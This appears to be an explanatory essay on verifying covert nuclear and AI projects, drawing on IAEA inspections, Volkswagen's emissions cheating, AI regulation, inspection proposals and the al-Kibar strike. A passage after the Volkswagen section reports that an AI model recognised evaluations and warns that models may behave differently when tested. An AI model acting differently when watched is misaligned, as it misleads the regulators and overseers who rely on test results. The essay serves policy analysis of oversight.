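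### North Korea and the first demand for a special inspection

Until Iraq's secret nuclear programme was exposed, the IAEA's directors had refused to work with intelligence services. In February 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, though it expected such special inspections to be rare, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The agency already had this power under its existing agreements but had mostly inspected only declared sites.

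The first test was North Korea, which reported in May 1992 that it had extracted a small quantity of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. It let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces and take samples in its laboratory, apparently without realising how much the samples could reveal. A former inspector interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, by the American government laboratory PNNL, recalls that the agency had only just acquired the technique through its work in Iraq.

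One way to date plutonium is to measure how much of it has decayed. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, but some of its plutonium-241 turns into americium every year. If t is the number of years since separation, then

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.0485t) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated and 16 per cent after three, so batches separated in different years have different ratios. The IAEA's analyses pointed to several operations, although North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium and the waste also came from different batches, and Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves that didn't match. In a statement published by the IAEA (1993), he told the Security Council that some plutonium must be missing from the declaration, but that the analysis could not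 show whether it was grams or kilograms.

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, extracting one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The agency therefore looked for a waste store, and in September 1992 North Korea let two officials into a building near the laboratory. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures from the construction period, supplied by a third party, later showed that the building had a lower storey, which workers had since covered with earth. The pictures also showed workers covering a second likely waste store and planting trees over it.

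On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of both places, the first time it had done so at undeclared sites. North Korea replied that they were military. It also objected that the agency was using information from a third party, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore evidence about where the missing waste might be. It offered to protect military secrets during a visit.

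A refusal alone would have been weak evidence, because a government would also keep foreigners out of an ordinary army base. This refusal meant more because the samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration and the agency had offered to protect its secrets. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the board didn't have to decide what was in the building. On 1 April the board reported North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea had already announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

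The case also changed what evidence the IAEA could use. At the board's meeting in February 1993, officials showed members satellite images from a third party for the first time. Another former official in the PNNL interviews considers this more important than the demand, because the agency already had the power to make one. The board had previously held that staff should not use information that only some states could supply, but after the meeting staff used it routinely.

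### The Additional Protocol and its limits

In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider access. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists its main additions as broader reporting on nuclear work, clearer procedures for visiting undeclared places, and multiple-entry visas for inspectors. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to meet their needs at a nearby place or by other means. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states now apply it.

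Inspections can leave considerable uncertainty even when a state cooperates, as South Africa did. In March 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It let IAEA inspectors go anywhere, interview former staff and read the production records of its enrichment plant. According to the National Academies, the inspectors recalculated the plant's output day by day and found it consistent with the declaration to within 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about 5 per cent of the total. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a first bomb. The inspectors found no sign of missing uranium, but measurements alone could not rule out a hidden weapon.

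### Evidence that the accused cannot see

Only a very small part of the information the IAEA uses comes from other states and organisations, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*. Staff compare this information with the inspected state's reports, earlier inspections, scientific papers and satellite images, and ask that state to explain any discrepancy. The agency admitted in a statement about Iran (IAEA (2009)) that it has "limited means" to establish independently whether such information is true.

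Jacques Baute, who led the agency's team on Iraq before the 2003 war, says in another PNNL interview that the team's long experience of Iraq let it recognise tips that repeated facts from fifteen years earlier. It gave more attention to claims that were new and inconsistent with what it knew. For each claim, he says, analysts should consider at least the possibilities that it is right and that it contains a flaw they can identify. Many tips led inspectors to places with no connection to nuclear work. These mistakes did little harm in Iraq, where the UN had given inspectors access everywhere, but the agency could lose its credibility if it demanded a special inspection elsewhere on a bad tip.

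Baute also found the flaws in the papers about uranium from Niger. The agency took several months to get them, but he saw within a couple of hours that they were wrong. Several governments had handled the papers and let them through. The case supports the complaint that states cannot answer accusations based on documents they have never seen. If the IAEA had received only a summary, nobody there could have noticed the signature of a minister who was no longer in office.

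The IAEA shares outside information with the accused state only if the supplier agrees. Suppliers have a legitimate reason to refuse, because a document may reveal which official copied it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Russia complained that the agency's work on Iran was "intelligence-driven" after a 2011 report that drew partly on such information. The dispute widened in 2012, when member states argued over the agency's plan to judge each country as a whole instead of building by building. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes years of consultation that did not end the debate. *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, from the foreign-policy blog LobeLog, quotes a demand that the agency disclose the origin of any information it had not collected itself and defend it before the board. It adds that there was no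 proof that anyone had fabricated the Iranian material.

Full disclosure would probably end the supply of tips. The agency can reduce the unfairness by using a tip only to choose where to look, and basing its findings on what inspectors collect there. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Israel had a strong motive to make Iran look guilty, but when the IAEA took samples there in February 2019, it found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The particles did not prove all of Netanyahu's claims, but they were evidence that did not depend on Israel's honesty.

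According to Russia in Global Affairs, Iran later refused requests to visit other places, arguing that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services gave the agency no right to ask. Iran gave way in August 2020, and inspectors found uranium particles at two more sites. Inspecting sites works less well for activities that involve no nuclear material, such as simulating a warhead on a computer. Inspectors then have little evidence except documents and witnesses, as they would with AI.

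### Volkswagen's road tests

Regulators can sometimes measure a company's product themselves instead of relying on its records. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers attached portable instruments to the cars and drove one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

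Their report, published in May 2014, found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's air regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a convincing explanation. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted this on 3 September. Its software recognised a laboratory test from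 clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The road tests were very strong evidence that the cars broke the limit but much weaker evidence of deliberate cheating, since a broken part could also have raised emissions. Repeated tests ruled out the innocent explanations one by one. Volkswagen also needed the regulators' permission to sell its next models, so it could not wait for them to lose interest.

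Outside researchers can test an AI model in a similar way once a company has released it, but not while the company uses it only internally. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be under evaluation. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a developer may not have planned this, but the test results could still mislead a regulator.

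### What regulators can demand from AI companies

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. If the answers are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can then require the company to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

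A company that ignores a request, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Fines that large give companies a strong reason to answer honestly if they think the AI Office could discover a lie.

The rules on general-purpose models do not expressly let the AI Office enter a building, whereas the Commission's competition officials can search a company's offices unannounced. The AI Office therefore depends on what the company sends, unless it has other evidence to check it against. A company can answer a general question about unreported models with a general denial. But if an insider's tip includes an internal project name and the dates of a training run, the AI Office can ask for the records of that run. The company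 then has to produce them, explain why they don't exist or lie about something specific.

American states have weaker powers. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An internal email that contradicted a published risk summary could therefore be evidence of a violation even if the model was legal. SB 53 creates no inspectors. The attorneys general of California and New York would rely largely on their general powers to subpoena documents and witnesses to get internal files, and might need a court to enforce a subpoena if the company resisted.

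Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028, which should give regulators an outside check on whether companies follow their safety frameworks. The audits' value will depend on how much the auditors can see and who chooses them. Supermicro's auditors allegedly counted replica servers in a warehouse, and an auditor who reads only the files an AI company selects could make a similar mistake.

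### Why software leaves less behind than uranium

Uranium processing releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, and inspectors who arrived that August found it extensively renovated. Their samples still contained enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations, and in October Iran admitted having tested centrifuges there with uranium. But Iran said that some of the particles had arrived on second-hand foreign equipment, and in 2005 the agency concluded that this was largely true of the highly enriched ones.

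A model's weights leave no such residue. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second office connection could copy it to another country in under half an hour. Iraq needed about 100 trucks to move its magnets, and inspectors could photograph the trucks from a water tower. The six hours' notice Iraq received in 1991 would be more than enough to move or delete a model.

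Deleting a model leaves behind the chips, electricity bills, invoices and memories of the people who built it. Colleagues and cloud companies may also have copies of messages and logs. Deletion can itself become evidence of guilt. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that employees had destroyed documents after learning that regulators were about to discover its emissions-cheating software. Investigators recovered some of the files. But a regulator who finds a clean server still needs some other reason to look for missing files.

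Electronic records are also easier to falsify than paper ones. The National Academies note that forensic experts should be able to spot recent changes to paper records, while electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. As a partial remedy, a company could send an inspector a digital fingerprint of each day's logs as it writes them. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file would change the code. The inspector could later check the logs against the fingerprints without having held the company's secrets in the meantime. This would expose later tampering, but not a log that was false from the start.

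### Proposals for inspecting AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most obvious model for inspecting suspected AI sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power. A challenge can damage relations, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

The convention's timetable would also work badly for AI. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the state can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the suspect site. A state would struggle to clean a chemical plant thoroughly in that time, but it could delete software in the first hour. Inspectors looking for AI work would need to have logs and machines preserved as soon as they gave notice.

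Scher suggests international search warrants, which a judge appointed with the host state's consent could approve. He also proposes keeping inspectors permanently inside the most important AI companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. His ideas assume a treaty restricting AI research, which no government has agreed to, and he acknowledges that some are not ready to use. At companies that have declared themselves, resident inspectors seem more promising than surprise searches because they would be there before anyone had a reason to delete anything, though they could not help with a laboratory that nobody knew existed.

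*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate methods for checking how thousands of chips are used over several months. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

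The equipment could address the problem of undeclared work inside a declared building. A company would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts on trusted computers to see whether they got the same results. If a fraction f of the records were false and inspectors repeated n parts, the chance of catching at least one false record would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a company's records were false, inspectors who repeated 60 randomly chosen parts of the recorded work would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes that a false record always fails the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting records designed to pass it as an unsolved problem. Since a company could also leave a run out of its records, inspectors would compare the declared work with the electricity the chips had used.

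That comparison would have to be very accurate. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for their use only to within 5 per cent, as in South Africa, 50,000 could be used for something else. A 90-day training run at the American states' threshold needs only about 37,000. Baker and colleagues expect that companies or states will be able to get round the equipment until much more research is done.

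Interviews could start sooner, and the IAEA already uses them. Inspectors can question people separately and look for inconsistencies, but witnesses may be too frightened to talk. Before the 2003 war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, yet many scientists insisted on having an official present or on recording the conversation. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but this would discourage researchers from revealing what their country was hiding.

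The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret. If each of n people had the same independent chance f of revealing it, the formula above would give the chance that at least one did.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of telling | Each has a 1% chance of telling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 7,000 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The figures are illustrative, but Iraq's experience suggests that even 0.1 per cent can be too high an estimate. Its nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists, yet outside governments did not discover the magnets before the war. Fear probably kept most of the scientists silent, and many may have known only their own part. Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers' families to raise the chance that each person will talk. But Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share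 of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer people, leaving inspectors with fewer witnesses to interview.

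## Acting when the evidence is incomplete

Inspections take time, and a suspect state or company can refuse them, so a government often has to decide what to do while still unsure. A mistake generally does more harm when the action is more severe, and the suspect also learns something from most actions.

| Action | Cost if the suspicion is false | What the suspect may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | Staff time | Nothing, unless it notices |
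| Ask privately | Some embarrassment | That someone suspects it |
| Demand an inspection | Less credibility for the next demand | Which site is under suspicion |
| Publish the accusation | Public loss of credibility | Much of the evidence, perhaps the source |
| Impose sanctions | Harm to an innocent company or country | The grounds, if it goes to court |
| Sabotage the project | Damage to harmless work, possible retaliation | That an enemy had access |
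| Attack the site | Deaths, possibly war | That the attacker knew what was there |

### How sure a government needs to be

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between acting and holding back. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is true. Let C1 be the net cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off the government is for having acted if the suspicion is false. Let C2 be the net cost of failing to act if the suspicion is true. Acting is the better choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

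p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Suppose a regulator suspects that a company has trained a model without reporting it. Missing a real violation might do nine times as much harm as making a discreet inquiry that turns out to be mistaken. In that case, the regulator should inquire once the probability of a violation passes 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

For an attack, the harms might be the other way round. Bombing a harmless site does a harm of 9. Failing to bomb a real weapons site does a harm of only 1 on balance, because even a justified attack kills people and may start a war, and milder measures might have stopped the project. The threshold for attacking is then 90 per cent. In the earlier example of the engineer's tip, one report raised the probability from 1 to 9 per cent, just short of the threshold for a discreet inquiry. A second, independent report raised it to 50 per cent, which is more than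 enough for an inquiry but far too low for an attack.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake would be than the other. Officials have to agree on that ratio, but they don't have to put a figure on the harm a war would do.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Suppose either mistake would cause a loss of 10 and the probability that the project is real is 60 per cent. That is above the 50 per cent threshold, so the formula favours acting now, with an expected loss of 4. But if an inspection next month would settle the question, and a month's delay would cause a loss of 1 if the project were real, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.6. Acting now would be better only if the loss from delay were more than about 6.7.

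Other consequences are hard to include in C1 and C2. The suspect may retaliate to an extent nobody can predict. Acting on a fact that only three people knew may expose the one who reported it. An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less than before. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not returned to them by September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA does not know how much of it remains.

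### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In 2007 the United States and Israel had nearly the same evidence about a building in the Syrian desert and made different decisions. Unnamed officials told reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that American intelligence had been collecting reports of contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials since 2001. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but didn't know what kind or where it was happening. In 2005 they heard of a joint project in the Deir al-Zor region. They searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates at al-Kibar. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling that would have marked it as a reactor, and Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide its shape.

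Several dozen photographs, taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building during construction, settled the question in the spring of 2007. Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from a computer in Vienna belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later told Ynetnews that Meir Dagan, the director of the Mossad, had brought them to him.

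Israel wanted American help, so it had a motive to exaggerate. The CIA checked Israel's photographs against its own satellite images, which Israel could not have altered. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched, and analysts could follow a ventilation duct from inside the reactor hall to the window where it came out in the satellite images. The tubes in the top of the reactor were arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, a type no other country had built for 35 years. A reporter at the briefing objected that the design had long been public, so the resemblance was better evidence of what the building was than of who had helped build it.

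Hayden gave President George W. Bush four judgements, each with its own level of confidence. Arms Control Wonk (2011) reproduces the journalist Bob Woodward's account of the meeting, and the officials' later briefing is consistent with it.

| Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs matched to satellite images |
| North Korea and Syria had worked together on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | Repeated visits by staff from Yongbyon |
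| North Korea had helped to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the attack | The design, and a cargo sent in 2006 |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use |

The last judgement relied on ruling out other uses. No power lines left the building, so it was not meant to generate electricity. Officials also said it was poorly suited to research, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted that they gave few details about this. But a weapon also needs a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel and a team to design the bomb, and the CIA had found neither.

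When Bush's advisers met on 17 June, only Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the site, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb*, which relies on Elliott Abrams, then a White House official. In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, Abrams recalls that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to tell the IAEA, demand immediate inspections, and go to the Security Council if Syria refused. Bush chose that plan. In his memoir, which Ynetnews summarises, he writes that bombing without warning would have caused "severe blowback" and that a covert raid was too risky. He told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he couldn't justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

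Olmert answered that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor. He and Bush were weighing the evidence for different claims. Bush wanted to be sure that Syria had a weapons programme, which his agencies supported only with low confidence. For Olmert a reactor was enough, and nobody seriously doubted that the site was one. They also faced different risks. Syria was Israel's neighbour and enemy, so Israel had more to lose by doing nothing. Bush had already gone to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and a second mistake would have damaged him more than a first.

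Israel also faced a deadline. Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* explains that bombing the reactor after Syria loaded fuel would have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. That would have made even a justified attack more harmful, reducing C2 and raising the threshold. American officials judged that the reactor could have started at any time from early August, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Rice's plan might have produced better evidence, but Syria would have learned that its reactor had been discovered and could have stalled until the fuel was loaded.

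Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The American officials said that Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light".

### What the inspectors concluded

Syria covered the wreckage with tarpaulins, demolished the remains on 10 October, then buried the site and put a new building on top. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria would not let them return. In May 2011 the agency judged it "very likely" that the destroyed building had been a reactor, and the following month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2024).

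Stronger evidence came only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a site that Assad's government had never declared. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, which the agency concluded had been made in Syria. A reactor the size of Yongbyon's holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods were roughly one full load.

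Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the IAEA still described the building as "very likely" a reactor, but the fuel makes any other explanation unlikely. It remains unclear whether the reactor was meant for weapons. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The IAEA listed the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store as undeclared facilities, but did not list a plant for extracting plutonium.

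### What "low confidence" means

The American officials who had "low confidence" that the reactor was for weapons nevertheless believed that it was. They told reporters that the phrase described how much direct evidence they had. American intelligence agencies use one scale for how likely something is, on which "very likely" now means 80 to 95 per cent, and another for how good the evidence is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50 per cent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because news of an injured player could change the figure.

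Most people hear "low confidence" as "probably not". At the 2008 briefing, one reporter asked whether the United States had told the Israelis about its low confidence, and the officials spent several minutes trying to explain. *Cloak and stagger*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called it "linguistic fumbling". It is less clear whether Bush misread the phrase. By Woodward's account, Hayden stressed the low-confidence judgement to underline his uncertainty. A 2011 Washington Post article disputing Woodward's version said Bush's advisers had few doubts about what Syria was doing, and that analysts kept to low confidence only because they had no photographs of a plutonium plant. Both accounts could be true, since Bush may have understood the phrase and still wanted firmer evidence before risking a war.

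The threshold for acting applies to the probability. Confidence indicates how far the next piece of evidence might move that probability, and so how much a government could gain by waiting for it. A 70 per cent estimate held with low confidence is a good reason to keep looking if there is time.

Patricia Wald, a federal judge who served on the WMD Commission, proposed in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006) that analysts require stronger proof for a finding likely to lead to war than for one used in routine planning. She compared this to American law, under which police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In the Iraq case, she argued, analysts had in effect demanded proof that the weapons did not exist. Some Energy Department analysts who doubted a key piece of evidence went along with the nuclear judgement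 because their department did not want to contradict it before the war.

Wald's proposal would discourage careless findings, but it doesn't address the opposite mistake of missing a real weapons programme, which may also do a government serious harm. An analyst who keeps quiet until the proof is overwhelming accepts that risk on the government's behalf. It would be clearer for analysts to report the probability and for elected leaders to choose the threshold for acting. This works only if leaders and the public learn of the analysts' doubts. Wald notes that 15 of the 40 caveats in the secret estimate on Iraq were missing from the published version. She would let politicians disagree with the agencies in public, provided they didn't present their own view as the agencies'.

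Intelligence practice had changed somewhat by the time of al-Kibar. In 2005 Hayden, then deputy director of national intelligence, told Congress that policymakers would need "a higher tolerance for ambiguity". Two years later he gave Bush four separate judgements about al-Kibar instead of one verdict.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Syria did not retaliate, and in 2011 it entered a civil war, during which Islamic State fighters held much of the region around the site. These events make Olmert look right and Bush wrong, and Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) assessed the strike favourably with the war in view. But nobody in the 2007 discussions could have relied on that war happening.

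Syria's restraint is also weak evidence that the risk had been small. Suppose one adviser put the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent. A quiet outcome was 90 per cent likely if the first was right and 60 per cent likely if the second was, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.5. It would take many such strikes to show which adviser had judged better.

Similar reasoning can end badly. On 20 August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which US officials had linked to chemical weapons largely because of a soil sample collected by a CIA agent. The US government never publicly proved the charge, and the following year it released the owner's frozen assets. A fair assessment of either case considers what officials knew, what else they could have found out, and how long they had. By that standard the al-Kibar judgement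 was much better founded, because it drew on dozens of photographs that analysts had checked against independent images.

Bush's choice is harder to assess, since Israel acted before anyone could try Rice's plan.

### Proving a charge without losing the source

A government that wants others to believe an accusation has to show them evidence, which may reveal how it was obtained. In May 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams to Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union changed its codes, and Britain could no longer read its diplomatic messages. The United States lost much less when it showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 spy plane two years earlier and already knew what the aircraft could do.

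After the strike on al-Kibar, the United States said nothing in public for more than seven months because, officials said, they feared publicity would push Syria into retaliating against Israel. Officials briefed only 22 members of Congress during that time, and The Washington Times (2008) reported complaints about a "veil of secrecy". They went public in April 2008 because the danger had receded and they hoped to press North Korea into a full account of its nuclear work. They showed some of the photographs but wouldn't say who took them or which country supplied them. Reporters could see that the windows matched, but they had to trust the government on everything else.

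The delay let Syria finish clearing the site long before inspectors could look at it. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, promised to investigate the American information, according to VOA, but by then the building was gone. Telling the agency in confidence before the attack would have preserved more evidence, though it would also have increased the risk of a leak.

With AI, the danger to the source may be greater. A screenshot of a company's internal training dashboard might be the best proof that an unreported model exists, but the company could check who had opened that page. A regulator can reduce the risk by using the tip only to decide which records to request, as the IAEA can with outside information, and then publishing what the company hands over. This doesn't protect the source if only two or three people could have known what to ask for.

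### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that built AI far beyond its rivals' would threaten them whether or not it kept control of the system, so its rivals would act before finding out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that sabotage is easier than protection, because data centres above ground cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles and building one underground would take three to five times as long. On this reasoning, a state that expects its rivals to wreck such a project has little reason to start it.

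They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. They also want large data centres built far from cities.

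The threat works only if rivals can find the project in time and tell that it is dangerous. The largest data centres are easy to find, but a state could hide many chips in smaller ones. Judging what a data centre is for is harder still. At al-Kibar, the reactor's design pointed to plutonium, yet the CIA had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. The outside of a data centre gives even less evidence of its purpose. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections, some by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, so that states would not sabotage ordinary services.

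Without them, a state following the decision rule would act on a 10 per cent chance that a project was a real bid for dominance, if it thought missing such a bid would be nine times worse than sabotaging a harmless project. Up to nine in ten of the projects it attacked at that level of certainty would be harmless.

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, responded in 2025 that the nuclear comparison is misleading. The nuclear threat is to retaliate after a launch, which is unmistakable, whereas the threat against AI projects is to strike first on the basis of a forecast. AI improves gradually, and there is no agreed point at which a rival has gone too far. Sabotage may also fail to stop a project, because the developer may have copies of its code and weights elsewhere.

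One reply is that deterrence does not require certainty, since a government might give up a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars if it faced even a modest chance of losing it. That seems plausible for the biggest projects, whose builders can't hide them and have the most to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to fill many of the gaps in the evidence, because most AI companies run on ordinary office software that intelligence services can break into.

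The argument is less convincing for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs are unpredictable enough for an attack to pass as an ordinary fault. A developer that blames its own software will fix it and carry on, without learning that a rival is prepared to stop the project.
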